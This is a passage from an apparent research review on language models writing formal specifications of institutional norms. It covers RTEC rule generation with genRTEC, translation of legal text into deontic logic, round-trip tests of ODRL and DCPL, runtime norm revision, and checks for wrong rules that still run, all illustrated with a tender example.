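The result also depends on who does the encoding. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly and about 3% matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, 26% to 53% matched in meaning.

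Maintaining a specification also takes work. *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) describes manual revision as tedious and error-prone, because a designer has to spot the problems in long logs.

### A language for events and periods

Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, present genRTEC, a set of prompts with which a language model writes rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC). RTEC is a version of the Event Calculus for live streams of events, such as the messages in a large electronic market. Like InstAL, it has rules that start and end facts. For the tender, one rule could open the bidding and another could end it:

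```text
initiatedAt(bidding(T) = open, Time) :-
    happensAt(issueCall(Buyer, T), Time),
    holdsAt(roleOf(Buyer) = buyer, Time).

terminatedAt(bidding(T) = open, Time) :-
    happensAt(deadline(T), Time).
```

If the buyer issues the call on Monday at 9:00 and the deadline passes on Friday at noon, RTEC computes that bidding was open for the whole period in between. A different kind of rule combines such periods:

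```text
holdsFor(mayBid(A, T) = true, I) :-
    holdsFor(registered(A, T) = true, I1),
    holdsFor(bidding(T) = open, I2),
    intersect_all([I1, I2], I).
```

If Alice registers on Wednesday, her permission to bid lasts from Wednesday until Friday at noon, the overlap of the two periods.

### From a description to rules

The genRTEC method uses five kinds of prompt:

1. One explains RTEC's basic vocabulary, such as `happensAt` and `initiatedAt`.
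2. One gives the grammar of both kinds of rule, with worked translations. In the experiments, these examples came from the monitoring of ships.
3. One lists the events in the new system. For the tender, an entry might read "`submitBid(A, B, T)`: agent A submits bid B in tender T".
4. An optional one lists fixed background facts.
5. A series of prompts describes the system's parts one at a time and asks for the rules for each.

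The designer can reuse the first two prompts for any system and has to write only the rest. The model receives no corrections along the way.

Kouvaras and colleagues found that results improve when the designer numbers alternative conditions and tells the model to reuse facts it has already defined. If two definitions depend on each other, it also helps to tell the model that one of them will come later, since models otherwise tend to write inconsistent rules.

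The descriptions in these prompts are already close to specifications. A typical one states that a vote counts only while the motion is in its voting stage, and that the vote resets when a new round begins. So although the method saves the designer from learning RTEC, somebody still has to decide what the rules are and express them precisely.

### How well the generated rules worked

Kouvaras and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, five times each, on three protocols for agents. In one, based on the NetBill system, customers and merchants negotiate the sale of digital goods. In another, a committee proposes, debates and votes on motions. In the last, two agents argue about a claim and a third declares the winner.

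They scored each generated specification by running it and a hand-written one on the same events and comparing the periods RTEC computed. The F1 score is 1 when the periods match exactly, and it falls when the generated rules miss correct periods or add false ones.

| Protocol | Hand-written rules | Conditions in them | Hand-written version public? | Model with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
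| Negotiation | 15 | 27 | Yes | Claude |
| Voting | 15 | 29 | Yes | Claude |
| Argumentation | 24 | 61 | No | GPT-5 |

The argumentation result is the most convincing because Kouvaras and colleagues wrote those rules themselves and kept them private, whereas the models may have seen the public specifications in training. They also tested the models on four other subjects, including suspicious ship movements and compliance with clinical guidelines, and at least one model did almost perfectly on each.

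However, these results are for the best model on each task, and all three models lost points on at least one of the agent protocols. A designer with no hand-written version for comparison would not know which model to trust. Today's models are considerably stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes.

The designer uses the language model only to write the specification. Ordinary software then applies the rules, so the institution doesn't need to call a model for every message. With few exceptions, the most accurate generated specifications ran about as fast as the hand-written ones.

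Kouvaras and colleagues also measured how closely the text of the generated rules matched the hand-written ones, as an estimate of how much a person would have to correct. Four kinds of error lowered the scores:

| Error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "or" | Claude let a concession in an argument take effect only if it was unobjectionable *and* nobody objected; either should have been enough | Concessions took effect far less often |
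| Missing rule | Gemini left out the rule that resets votes | Old votes could count in later rounds |
| Wrong number of arguments | GPT-5 and Gemini added the merchant to a customer's duty to pay through a server | Correct periods, but a lower score and much slower processing |
| Unnecessary rule | GPT-5 wrote rules to end each stage of a motion, which RTEC does automatically when the next stage begins | Almost none |

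Speed and resemblance to the original are not reliable signs that a specification is accurate. Claude's mistake made RTEC faster because it left fewer effects to compute, and the unnecessary rules made a specification look less like the original without changing what it did.

### Working from real legal text

Horner and colleagues set their models a harder task, because the source text was written for people. The models had to translate part of an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints into Defeasible Deontic Logic, a language in which rules have exceptions and a ranking settles conflicts between rules.

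OpenAI's o3 wrote 57 rules, of which 36 fully matched a rule in an expert version, covering 69% of the expert's 52 rules. The true accuracy is probably higher, because the scoring counted a correct rule as wrong if the expert had left it out or combined it with another. Human coders also rarely agree, so a mismatch isn't necessarily the model's error. In every reported configuration, the models correctly labelled all the items they marked as obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

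The models had trouble with cross-references between clauses. For example, one clause allows a company to close a complaint if it has complied with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable name for this compliance but did not use it when they translated those other clauses, so no rule would establish that the company had complied.

### Does the choice of notation matter?

Languages for norms differ in how easily a language model can write them, a property Sileno and Marino call "modelling fitness". Their December 2025 workshop paper, *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, compares ODRL, a web standard for policies on the use of digital content, with DCPL, a research language for norms.

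Neither language came with a program that could answer questions about the rules, so Sileno and Marino tested the translations with a round trip. A model translated a short scenario into the formal language, then back into English, then into the formal language again. They compared the two English texts with each other, and did the same for the two formal ones. The table gives the range of average scores for four OpenAI models on 48 scenarios, when the prompt contained both the language's schema (its formal structure) and some examples. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

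| Comparison | DCPL | ODRL |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the English texts | 0.78–0.83 | 0.58–0.75 |
| Form of the formal texts | 0.41–0.68 | 0.94–1.00 |
| Values in the formal texts | 0.44–0.83 | 0.36–0.51 |
| Form and values together | 0.34–0.60 | 0.36–0.49 |

The ODRL texts kept their form almost perfectly but lost much of the content, so a buyer who knew only that a file was well-formed would have little reason to trust it. With GPT-5 mini, adding only the schema produced the most consistent formal texts but the least faithful English texts, especially for ODRL.

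Sileno and Marino call these experiments preliminary, and the scores varied widely between scenarios. They expected models to do better with languages that are common in their training data. ODRL is presumably far more common in that data than DCPL, yet it preserved less of the meaning, so an obscure language may not be at much of a disadvantage if the prompt explains it well.

### When the agents ask for new rules

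A specification also has to change after it goes into use. Morris-Martin and colleagues let the agents in an InstAL institution request changes while it runs. Their method uses no language model, but it provides a procedure into which one could fit:

1. An agent's action has an unwanted result. The agent reports the action, the result, what it expected and why.
2. A "synthesiser", an agent that looks after a group of others, collects up to seven consecutive states from around the time of the action.
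3. XHAIL, a program that learns logical rules from examples, searches for a change to the InstAL rules that would have prevented the result.
4. The other synthesisers test whether their own agents could perform the action under the new rules, and vote.
5. If a majority agrees, a final program called the Oracle compares the change with a list of unacceptable ones. If the change passes, it takes effect.

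They tried this in a simulated building where eight agents visited two rooms. They planted faults in the rules and ran each experiment eight times.

| Planted fault | Correct revision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room commits a violation | Delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| No rule records that an agent is in a room | Add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| A capacity limit applies even during meetings | Add an exception | 8 of 8 |
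| The early-arrival rule, and another rule with an impossible condition | Delete the rule and the condition | 8 of 8 |

The failures occurred because a synthesiser has data only on what happens to its own agents and sometimes lacked the necessary examples. In the capacity experiment, XHAIL sometimes proposed deleting the limit, and the Oracle rejected these proposals.

The search can also become very slow. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes in a review of such methods that finding a minimal revision of norms is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Morris-Martin and colleagues kept the search small by marking in advance which rules could change.

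The agents in these experiments obeyed every norm and blamed the institution for every problem. Bidders with money at stake would be less trustworthy. The synthesisers' vote tests whether agents could perform an action, not whether the change is fair. In the tender, a proposal to accept bids after the deadline could easily win a majority because it would let every bidder bid late. Only the Oracle's list would protect bidders who had submitted on time. Morris-Martin and colleagues suggest that a higher institution could take over the Oracle's job. In the framework by King and colleagues, each revision that fails the higher institution's check becomes an example of what the next revision must avoid.

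A language model could propose changes in place of XHAIL, and a solver could then test each proposal against the recorded events. No such version appears to have been published. De Vos (2025) still presents the method with XHAIL in a November talk, *Evolving Normative Systems*.

### Wrong rules that run

A rule with a syntax error fails when somebody tries to load it. A wrong rule that runs is more dangerous, because the institution applies it to everyone in every tender and records the results as official. An evaluator that misreads a prompt, by contrast, may do so only once. Suppose the buyer's description lets a firm withdraw its bid "if bidding is still open or the buyer agrees". If the model writes "and" instead of "or", a firm that withdraws on Wednesday, while bidding is open, stays bound by its price unless the buyer consents. If the model leaves out the rule that ends the bidding,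 late bids remain valid.

A compiler can detect when a rule requires a fact that no rule establishes, as in the telephone code. Kouvaras and colleagues plan to return the RTEC compiler's findings to the language model so that it can correct its rules. But this check would not distinguish between the two versions of the withdrawal rule, because both would compile.

A check on the design could find duties that nobody can fulfil. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) represents a procedure as a Petri net and compares what each agent can do at every stage with its duties and institutional powers. In its example, an owner instructs a broker to sell some goods, but a creditor of the broker seizes them first. The broker still has a duty to sell goods it no longer has. If the broker instead becomes insolvent before the sale, it loses the power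 to sell but can still hand over the goods. In the tender, this comparison would show that an evaluator who must name a winner cannot do so when nobody bids. It would probably miss the withdrawal rule, since a firm could still withdraw with the buyer's consent.

Test cases are the most direct way to catch that mistake. The procurement officer could write a few short histories in ordinary language with the right outcomes, such as "Alice withdraws on Wednesday without asking, and her bid no longer counts", and the software could run them. InstAL's solver could go further and search for any history in which a late bid counts, but somebody has to think to check for that.

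A person could also read the rules in an English translation. An automatic round trip like Sileno and Marino's would be less reliable. If the model turned "or" into "and" when it first formalised the text, the English translation would also contain "and", and the second formal version would match the first perfectly. The original English and the translation would differ by a single word, so a program that scores similarity might not detect the error.

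With less effort, the officer could have several models write the specification and run all the versions on the same events. In the genRTEC experiments, the models often made different mistakes, so the officer could use disagreements between versions to find rules worth reading. Nobody appears to have tested this for institutional rules, and it would miss any error that all the models share.

### Little evidence for the older languages

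No published study appears to use a language model to write specifications in ISLANDER, MOISE or OperA, though related work uses other notations. *Towards the LLM-Based Generation of Formal Specifications from Natural-Language Contracts* (2024) covers Symboleo, a contract language based on the Event Calculus, and *LLM-Based Policy Generation for Distributed Adaptive Systems* covers policies in a web ontology language.

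The genRTEC results would probably carry over best to InstAL, whose rules have a similar form. In MOISE, a model could write a valid file with a subtle fault, such as an extra goal that delays the evaluator's deadline. ISLANDER's editor would catch structural mistakes in a generated scene but not a wrong condition on an arc.

For OperA, a language model might be more useful for checking specifications than for writing them. Horner and colleagues' models were most reliable at telling obligations from permissions, and the formula and explanation in OMNI's sample contract disagree about that distinction.
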